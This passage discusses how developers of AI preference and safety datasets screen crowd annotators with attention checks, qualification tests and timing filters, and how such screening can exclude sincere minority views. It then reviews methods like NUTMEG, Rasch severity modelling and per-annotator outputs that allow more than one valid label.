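Researchers who publish datasets are often more open. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the rules for a preference dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries. Everyone first completed ten training conversations. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and annotators who failed two or more had to leave. Groups of 500 could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of their tests. Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and auditors rated a sample of these explanations. The project removed more than 350 people, roughly a tenth of those who took part, for failing several checks. Only the attention tests required a particular choice, and in those just one response was relevant to the prompt.

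Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter test of judgement for *RiskCueBench*, a set of videos for checking whether AI models can see danger coming. Annotators watched scenes such as protests, traffic and people lighting fires, and decided whether there was a risk. To qualify, Mechanical Turk workers had to label 50 videos and match the experts' risk labels more than 98% of the time. One mistake gives exactly 98%, so workers had to match every one. Seven annotators qualified.

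The experts reached 96% consensus on the 60 videos they used to develop the guidelines, and only after discussing their disagreements. Someone who matched the answer key 96% of the time would get all 50 right in 13% of attempts, and someone who matched it 99% of the time would do so in 61%. The rule is easier to defend for arson than for protests. Whether a person is pouring petrol in a shop is close to a matter of fact, and two students with three hours' training matched the experts' risk labels on all 20 videos they labelled. How threatening a protest looks may depend more on what viewers think of protesters and the police.

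### Checks during the work

A qualification test can't reveal who will stop paying attention later, so developers also hide questions with known answers in the real work. In the study by Nangia and colleagues, experts had answered one in ten questions, and annotators who got fewer than half of these right lost access to the task. Each question had five options, so random clicking would get about 20% right, while a careful person should get well over 50%. The rule removed seven people, all of whom had already passed an entry test. That test was also lenient. It required at least three correct answers out of five, so someone who matched the experts 85% of the time would pass 97% of the time.

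The same 50% floor would be nearly useless for "safe" or "unsafe" labels. More than half of random clickers would reach it by luck, and a spammer who always gave the same answer would reach it every time if half the gold questions were safe. If all of them were safe, a spammer who always chose "safe" would get a perfect score. The five check items in *Whose View of Safety?*, such as an ordinary photo of an Irish dog, were all harmless, so the project needed its separate rule about too many "not harmful" answers. Gold questions for safety data should include both plainly harmful and plainly harmless items.

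*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project that did this. Each batch of 40 questions included an attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets that the researchers had labeled in advance. They chose inoffensive and highly offensive tweets on which they expected no disagreement. They deleted every batch with two or more failures, which removed 12% of the data. Some of the deleted work may have been careful. If careful people change a quarter of their answers when asked again, they would fail both repeats in about 6% of batches, though the true figure is probably lower because people can remember an answer from the same batch.

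The number of failures a developer allows matters as much as the questions. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three attention checks in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded annotators who failed two. A careful person who passes each check 95% of the time would break that rule less than 1% of the time, but would break a rule allowing no failures 14% of the time. But a lenient rule catches fewer spammers when there are few labels to choose from. With two labels, half of random clickers would pass at least two of the three checks.

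Attention checks are also becoming weaker evidence that a person did the work, because a language model can easily follow an instruction to choose a given label. The same researchers therefore prohibited AI tools, blocked known browser agents, flagged annotators who selected or copied text, and excluded any flagged annotations. A rule like this could also flag an annotator who copies an unfamiliar slur to look it up, and who may be working more carefully than those who guess.

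Response times need similar caution. Zhang, Mille and colleagues noticed that one of their 12 workers agreed unusually little with the others, and checked the timing before drawing a conclusion. The worker had usually submitted a task in less time than it would take to read the document at 130 words a minute. Removing this worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. Checking the timing was better than relying on disagreement alone, but many adults read silently much faster than 130 words a minute, so a quick and careful reader could fail the same check.

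Time spent was also a poor filter on its own. From the unscreened workers in the later task, Zhang, Mille and colleagues kept only those who had spent at least the suggested reading time and finished three or more tasks. Agreement among the remaining 25 was almost as low as before.

*Whose View of Safety?* flagged anyone who took less than 20 minutes in total. The average was 37 minutes with a standard deviation of 21, so many ordinary raters could have been that fast. Reviewers then checked the time spent on each image and treated a run of very quick answers broken up by long pauses as a sign of poor work. This pattern can reveal someone who leaves the page open to look busy. But the study had also encouraged raters to take breaks from distressing images, so pauses alone should not count against anyone.

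### Who remains after screening

Projects rarely publish failure rates by group, so there is little direct evidence on whether these tests remove more people of a particular age, education, language or ethnicity. DICES-350 is an exception, and its checks removed a much larger share of the men than of the women. Small projects would struggle to detect even large differences. With 100 candidates from each of two groups, a developer would have only about an even chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 10%.

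People who pass qualification tests are often young and well educated, but the tests may not be the reason. About 75% of the InstructGPT contractors were under 35 and 90% had a degree, according to Chalkidis, although only 19 of about 40 answered the survey. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had not taken an agreement test, yet about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree. Crowdwork attracts some groups more than others, so to measure a test's effect, a developer would need to compare those who pass with those who apply, not with the general population.

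Language requirements more obviously affect who can take part. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* judged responses in French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi or English, but all of them needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices to the auditors. The paper warns that the data may not represent people in places where no English is spoken. An auditor could also mistake a good reason written in poor English for a careless one.

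A test with objectively correct answers can still change the measured preferences. In an experiment on generated images in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), annotators gave their preferences as probabilities. The chance of preferring X to Y and the chance of preferring Y to X should add up to no more than 100%. Removing everyone whose answers added up to more than 110% on any comparison cut the group from 60 people to 29. The direction of the preferences stayed the same, but they became stronger. The filter may have removed confused answers, as the paper argues, but it may also have removed people who were less sure what they preferred or less comfortable with numbers.

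Uneven removal would matter most on questions where groups disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* simulated panels of five raters and compared each ethnic group with everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag as biased 24 to 28 images that the other raters would pass as safe. If a test removed more people from one of these groups, the finished data would probably contain fewer of these flags.

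### Designing a test that keeps dissenters

The simplest improvement is to use test questions that honest people should answer the same way. Luo and colleagues moved some of their guidelines in this direction by having annotators describe what anyone could see instead of guessing at motives. For example, annotators had to describe someone holding an object and moving quickly towards another person, rather than write that the person "intends to attack". A developer can also try the questions first on people with different backgrounds and drop any that careful people answer differently.

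Some test questions have to resemble the real work, including its disputed items, and the developer can accept more than one answer to the disputed ones. On an 18-question test that allows one mistake, a candidate who sincerely disagrees with the tester on two questions always fails. If the developer accepts either answer to those two, and the candidate matches the tester on each of the others 95% of the time, the candidate passes 81% of the time.

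Written reasons can help to distinguish an unusual opinion from a guess, if someone reads them. Nangia and colleagues had one group of workers explain the reading questions they wrote, and examined 100 of the explanations. About 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, nearly all trivial, such as a remark that the question needed "good and deep knowledge". The rest were generally much better and often referred to details in the passage. A developer can therefore score whether a reason refers to the item and supports the chosen label, whether or not the reader agrees with it. More than half of the duplicates were in poor English, but repetition is a safer sign of carelessness, since a thoughtful person writing in a second language might also write poor English.

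Who grades the work also matters. Nangia and colleagues randomly assigned workers to different procedures, including two with several rounds of feedback and requalification. Experts graded every round in one of these, while promoted workers took over the grading after the first round in the other. Experts agreed with one another much more than the workers did (an alpha of 0.65 compared with 0.33), and their procedure produced harder questions that people could still answer. Peer grading was not an adequate substitute, and on an opinion task it would also let workers who hold the majority view decide who qualifies. Expert grading has the same weakness if the experts all hold similar views.

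Retries mainly help people who make random mistakes. With two attempts at the 18-question test, someone who matches the tester 95% of the time would pass 95% of the time instead of 77%, if the attempts are independent. Someone who disagrees with the answer key on principle would fail both times. A developer who offers retries should therefore check which questions candidates keep getting "wrong". If many attentive people give the same "wrong" answer twice, the key may be at fault.

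Developers can also set demographic quotas for the people who pass, since groups recruited in equal numbers may not stay equal after screening. The Community Alignment project missed its demographic targets, so it recruited a second wave from groups that were underrepresented in the first. It also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Quotas can restore a group's numbers, but if a judgement test excludes the members who disagree with the developer, a quota will fill their places with members who agree.

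To find out whether a test removes unreliable annotators or minority opinions, a developer could let a random sample of the people who fail do some of the real work. In the study by Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 112 attentive people failed the test, and paying 20 of them to complete the longer trial would have cost $150 before fees. Failed candidates who label clear items accurately and differ from other annotators only on disputed ones were probably excluded for their opinions. Those who also do badly on the clear items were rightly excluded.

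## Methods that allow more than one correct answer

Agreement scores, gold questions and most qualification tests compare an annotator's labels with one right answer per item, so sincere disagreement looks like error. To avoid this, researchers have tried giving each group of annotators its own right answer, asking annotators to defend their labels, estimating how strict each annotator is, and modelling every annotator separately.

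### A right answer for each group

NUTMEG, by Ivey and colleagues, changes one assumption in MACE, a model that gives each item a single true label and treats any other answer as spam. In NUTMEG, each group of annotators has its own true label for each item. As in MACE, annotator j answers in earnest with probability θⱼ, the competence score, and otherwise picks a label from a personal spamming pattern, ξⱼ. An earnest answer is the true label of the annotator's own group, so the model needs each annotator's group as input.

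Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, two possible labels and 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The groups held opposite opinions on "divisive" items, and the team varied the share of these items from none to all. Each annotator also had their own rate of spamming, or choosing a label at random, and the team varied the average rate from 0 to 25%. Each item received five labels. The team compared NUTMEG with five other methods, including majority voting, MACE and Dawid and Skene's model.

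The other methods recovered the majority's labels accurately, but because they return only one label per item, they inevitably got more of the minority's labels wrong as the share of divisive items rose. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels however often the groups disagreed. Raising the spamming rate from 0 to 25% reduced its accuracy for the minority by an average of 4.22%. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. When the groups rarely disagreed, however, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so it probably treated some spam as group opinion.

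NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data. With a minority of one-fifth and five labels per item, about a third of items have no label from the minority and another 41% have only one. In a second simulation, the team made 20% of items divisive, set the spamming rate at 10% and varied the size of the minority. With a minority of 30%, five labels per item were enough to get 92% of the minority's labels right. However, the groups agreed on 80% of items, and a method that always gave the majority's answer would get those right. If NUTMEG made no mistakes on the items where the groups agreed, it was right on only 60% of the divisive ones. With a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach 92%. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise developers to recruit enough people from each group instead of just collecting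 more labels.

The simulated data also matched NUTMEG's own assumptions. Every group was unanimous, each annotator's group was known, and every spammer answered at random. The simulation did not include fixed spammers, who caused the most problems for agreement scores.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, a collection of politeness and offensiveness ratings that includes the annotators' backgrounds. They trained language models to predict how each group would label a text, then compared the predictions with labels from people who had not contributed to the training data. The model trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or every annotator's separate labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. In the offensiveness examples, the team found disagreements over questions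 such as whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains vulgar language. People's answers to such questions may have little to do with their age or race. The test measured only the quality of the predictions, so it does not show whether the labels that NUTMEG discounted were careless.

### Annotators without a group of their own

How NUTMEG treats N, the sincere panel member who sees harm only where A, B and C don't, depends on which group, if any, N reported on a form. NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group who tries will give the same answer, so if N is in the same group as A, B and C, it will give N a competence near 0, as MACE does. If N has no recorded group, the developer has to leave N out or invent a group.

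Being the only member of a group doesn't help N much either. Nobody in the group can contradict N, but nobody can support N's labels either. Under the model, a lone annotator marks a reply unsafe with probability

θ/2 + (1 − θ)ξ

where ξ is the chance of clicking "unsafe" while spamming. N marked three replies in ten unsafe, so the best fit is any combination that makes this 0.3. One such combination is θ = 0 and ξ = 0.3, which describes someone clicking at random. Another is θ = 0.6 and ξ = 0, which describes someone who is usually trying. N's labels fit both equally well, so the model's built-in expectations determine the score. A second member who gave the same ten labels would change this, because two people who each clicked "unsafe" on a random 30% of replies would match on all ten only about 0.4% of the time.

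Very small groups are common in real data. In the dataset described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), over 80% of annotators were White and fewer than 1% were non-binary. Most comments had about four annotators, so fewer than 4% of those comments would have a label from a non-binary person. In POPQUORN, Ivey and colleagues dropped every group that had supplied 5% or less of the labels, so that the models would have enough data on the remaining groups.

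Combining traits makes the groups even smaller. Two genders, three age bands, four racial groups and two levels of education give 48 groups, so 150 annotators spread evenly would leave about three people in each. Ivey and colleagues avoided this by analyzing one trait at a time, but then NUTMEG can't represent an opinion that is common only among, say, older Black women.

Even large groups contain people who disagree with one another. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which analyzes the same hate speech data as Sachdeva and colleagues, does not treat race-linked differences in the ratings as stable properties of racial groups or of individual annotators. A standard form that asks about race and age may also miss relevant differences between annotators. For example, it would not have explained the apparent errors of the Venezuelan image labelers whom Fleisig and colleagues mention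 in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. Those apparent errors arose because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different sets of objects.

Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group annotators by how they label instead of by who they are, although they haven't tested this with NUTMEG. N could then join like-minded annotators from any background, if the project had any. But annotators who pasted answers from the same chatbot, or who always chose the longer response, would also be grouped together. NUTMEG would probably give that group its own true labels and its members high competence scores.

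Grouping by background also means collecting personal data. Ivey and colleagues think that better representation outweighs the risk, provided developers store the data responsibly. Their argument is weakest for someone like N, the only member of a group, because the "group opinion" is then one person's opinion and N gets little protection in return for the data. Recruiting more people from small groups would help with both problems, but Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can unfairly burden those groups, especially if the finished system doesn't serve them any better. They suggest using methods that need fewer labels and letting communities keep ownership of their data.

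### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Developers don't need to know an annotator's background if they can judge the reasons for a label. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VARIERR NLI* on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The design was the same as in the project whose data Chew and colleagues used: four annotators explained their labels for 500 pairs of sentences, and later judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The pairs came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and the four could give a pair more than one label.

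Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. In one example, the first sentence is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators wrote that the first sentence gives no maximum price, so the second neither follows from it nor contradicts it. Another called the pair a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reason. The team therefore counted "contradiction" as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the reason made sense.

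| Labels counted | Label-and-reason pairs | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepted the reason | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

People therefore stood by 89% of what they had written, and many items still had more than one defensible label.

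The team also tested how well a label's rarity predicts that it is wrong. They ranked the 878 different labels in the data by how few of the four annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Rare labels were more likely to be wrong, but deleting those 100 would also have removed 58 that somebody still defended. Counting the votes of 100 crowdworkers from the earlier project worked less well, identifying 35 errors. Considering the reasons given for the labels helped only slightly. The 100 labels with the fewest approvals from other annotators included 47 errors, and the 100 that GPT-4 rated least convincing included 46.

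These figures depend on treating an annotator's change of mind as proof of error. The annotators saw everyone's reasons when they reviewed their own, so some may have given up a sound minority reading because the others had read the pair differently. The annotator who chose "contradiction" could be one of them.

N would probably still accept the reasons for marking replies 4 to 6 unsafe, so self-review would keep those labels. Peer review would be riskier, because A, B and C might reject reasons they disagree with, when they are supposed to judge only whether a reason supports the label. F, the fixed spammer, could write "nothing harmful here" every time, and the others would accept it for most of the replies. R would have more trouble inventing ten reasons, unless a chatbot wrote them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators were master's students and the paper's first author, so the study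 doesn't show how well the method catches spammers. The team also hasn't tried the method on other tasks.

The method takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. All the annotators together spent 164 hours, or about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, 10,000 items would take nearly 3,300 hours. Having annotators review only their own labels would remove about three-quarters of the work in the second round, but they would no longer learn from other people's reasons. A developer could also use the method only to decide about particular annotators. At the same pace, 20 disputed items would take each person about an hour and 40 minutes.

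### Separating strict annotators from erratic ones

Rasch measurement comes from educational and intelligence testing. It models a person's chance of answering a question correctly as depending on their ability and the question's difficulty. A later version, for tests marked by human judges, also estimates how strict each judge is. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues used this version to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and colleagues describe, in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020). Kennedy's team paid 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers to rate about 50,000 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group, dehumanizes it or calls for violence against it.

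The model gives the odds that annotator j chooses answer k over the next milder answer, k − 1, when answering question i about comment n:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is how hateful the comment is (in NUTMEG, θ is competence), δᵢ is how extreme a comment has to be before people answer yes to the question, αⱼ is the annotator's severity, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k. The name "severity" is misleading, because a high value means that the annotator is slow to call anything hateful, so M, the strict member of the panel, would have a low one. If the other terms cancel out on a yes-or-no question, an annotator with a severity of 0 will answer yes 50% of the time, one with a severity of 1 will answer yes 27% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 will answer yes 73% of the time.

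An annotator might look strict only because they received unusually nasty comments. To prevent this, Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 26 comments covering the whole range from supportive to hateful. Six came from a small set that many others also rated, and the rest overlapped with other annotators' batches.

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, a revised version of the paper, Kennedy and colleagues call severity the annotator's "perspective" and argue that annotators needn't agree with one another as long as each interprets the questions consistently. Agreement in the corpus was low, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on all ten questions before the team merged some answer options. Yet the severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, so the data distinguished strict annotators from lenient ones very well.

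To find erratic annotators, the team used a fit statistic called infit:

infit = sum of (answer − expected answer)² / sum of expected variances

The expected answers already account for the annotator's severity. A value of 1 means the answers vary as much as the model predicts. A higher value suggests random answering, and a lower one suggests that the annotator favors certain options.

Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37. They also removed anyone who had named a targeted group, such as women or Muslims, in fewer than 20% of their comments. This second check worked well because annotators could finish fastest by answering that a comment targeted no group, which made the form skip most of the remaining questions. The team expected about 71% of comments to mention a group, and at least 23% of every batch certainly did. Annotators formed two clusters,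 one naming a group in around 73% of comments and the other in around 4%. Differences of opinion about hate speech are unlikely to explain the second cluster.

The two rules removed 24% of annotators, leaving 8,472. The team then filtered for speed, location, skipped demographic questions and extreme severity, among other things, which left 7,619 annotators and brought the total excluded to 31.6%. Sachdeva and colleagues give 8,472 as the number left after a similar list of filters. Neither paper reports how many people were removed for extreme severity alone.

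Some of these filters conflict with the purpose of the method. Someone who consistently considers almost nothing hateful can still fit the model well, and the severity term is meant to adjust for such people. Annotators could also leave demographic questions blank, so removing people who skipped too many may have excluded careful workers who valued their privacy.

The panel shows which kind of dissent the fit statistic can accommodate. Suppose that, for someone who marks three replies in ten unsafe, the model expects a 70% chance of "unsafe" on each of replies 1 to 3, 20% on each of replies 4 to 6, and 7.5% on each of the rest. N marked only replies 4 to 6, so N's infit is

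(3 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.075²) / (3 × 0.21 + 3 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.069) = 2.5

The table gives the results for everyone, after adjusting the expected answers for each person's severity.

| Annotator | Replies marked unsafe | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 |
| M (careful, stricter) | 1 to 6 | 0.5 |
| R (random spammer) | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 2.0 |
| N (sincere, sees harm elsewhere) | 4, 5, 6 | 2.5 |
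| F (fixed spammer) | None | Cannot be calculated |

Ten labels are far too few for a reliable infit, and A, B and C fall below the lower limit only because the example is so tidy. But the order of M, R and N would be a problem on a larger project too. M marks the three worst replies and then the next three, as someone with a lower threshold would. N passes over the replies rated most harmful under the model and marks milder ones. Rasch measurement places all the replies on a single line from harmless to harmful, which allows annotators to differ in where they draw the boundary but not in how they order the replies. N therefore looks more erratic than R, whatever group N belongs to. F's severity has no finite value, so only a filter for extreme severity would be likely to catch F.

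A developer could score annotators on more than one line. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) describes fitting a separate Rasch model to the texts about each social group, which gives every annotator eight scores instead of one. If replies 4 to 6 all contained medical advice, separate scores by topic could show that N is strict about medical advice and lenient about everything else. But the developer would have to think of the right topic and collect enough labels on it.

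The model can also lose part of M's opinion. It keeps M's labels but adjusts for M's strictness when it calculates how hateful each comment is. If M is stricter because such comments often target M, the adjustment removes part of what M knows. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that developers can instead feed each annotator's strictness into a prediction model, which can estimate how a strict or lenient reader would rate a new comment. This preserves M's view only if the developers use the predictions for strict readers.

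The questions can also cause poor fit. Kennedy and colleagues found that people didn't use all five answer options consistently on some questions, and reduced the genocide question to yes or no. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer the same ten questions. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds between answers were out of order, so a stronger answer could have a lower threshold than a milder one. The models still agreed closely about violence, with an alpha of 0.758. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a rating scale works, and a developer should check the scale before blaming annotators for erratic answers.

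### Modeling every annotator separately

A developer can also keep each annotator's labels separate and train a model to predict each person's answers. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this with a single language model that had a shared base and a separate output for each annotator. The base learned from all the labels, and each output learned from one annotator's labels.

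One method trains a model to predict each annotator's label separately. It was tested on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 social media posts and 18 annotators, who labeled about 4,800 posts each on average. A majority vote of the 18 predictions matched the real majority label slightly better than a model trained directly on majority labels did (an F1 of 0.595 compared with 0.573). The spread of the predictions also reflected how much annotators had disagreed better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. The extra outputs increased training time only from 20.5 to 22.3 minutes.

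N would get an output under this method without belonging to any group, and with enough labels that output could learn what N considers harmful. But F and R would also get outputs. F's would learn to predict "safe" every time, and the method doesn't test whether that reflects F's opinion.

The method also needs many labels from each person. On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments with 82 annotators, separate outputs improved the predictions for only two of six emotions. When the team kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the method did better on four of the six, although the differences were small. Meeting the data requirement therefore meant removing 35% of the annotators. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, each person rated 26 comments, which is almost no data for training an individual output. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators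 who agree with one another, but N might then have to share an output with people who hold other views.

They also warn against giving some annotators' outputs less weight in order to predict the majority label more accurately. Dissenters' outputs would lose the most weight, which could marginalize them more than an ordinary majority vote does. Yet one of their suggestions for sparse data is to use only the best-performing outputs. This is the same misuse if "best" means closest to the majority. If it means best at predicting new labels from the same annotator, the developer is testing self-consistency, much as ARTICLE does, and N has a better chance of staying.

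In *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, Jinadu and Ding (2023) tried to add error correction to separate outputs. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so labels that a network predicts badly early in training are often mistakes. A common remedy is to move these labels toward the network's prediction. Jinadu and Ding found that on opinion data the badly predicted labels were often minority opinions, which this remedy would erase. Their version has a setting for how strongly to correct, and higher values push more dissenting labels toward the majority.

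They report that the method coped well when they reversed 20% of the labels, but the right setting depends on how much of the disagreement is error, which a developer usually doesn't know. On the Gab data, 49% of the badly predicted labels matched the majority, compared with 55% of the others. Poor prediction was therefore only a weak sign of dissent, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the labels were mistakes.

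Separate outputs pose a greater privacy risk than group labels because each one models what a particular person finds hateful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues advise developers to consider how many annotators they have before using the method, and to release individual labels only anonymously and with consent. Removing names may not be enough on a project with 18 annotators, since coworkers could guess whose views an output represents. N's output would be among the easiest to recognize because its predictions would differ most from everyone else's.
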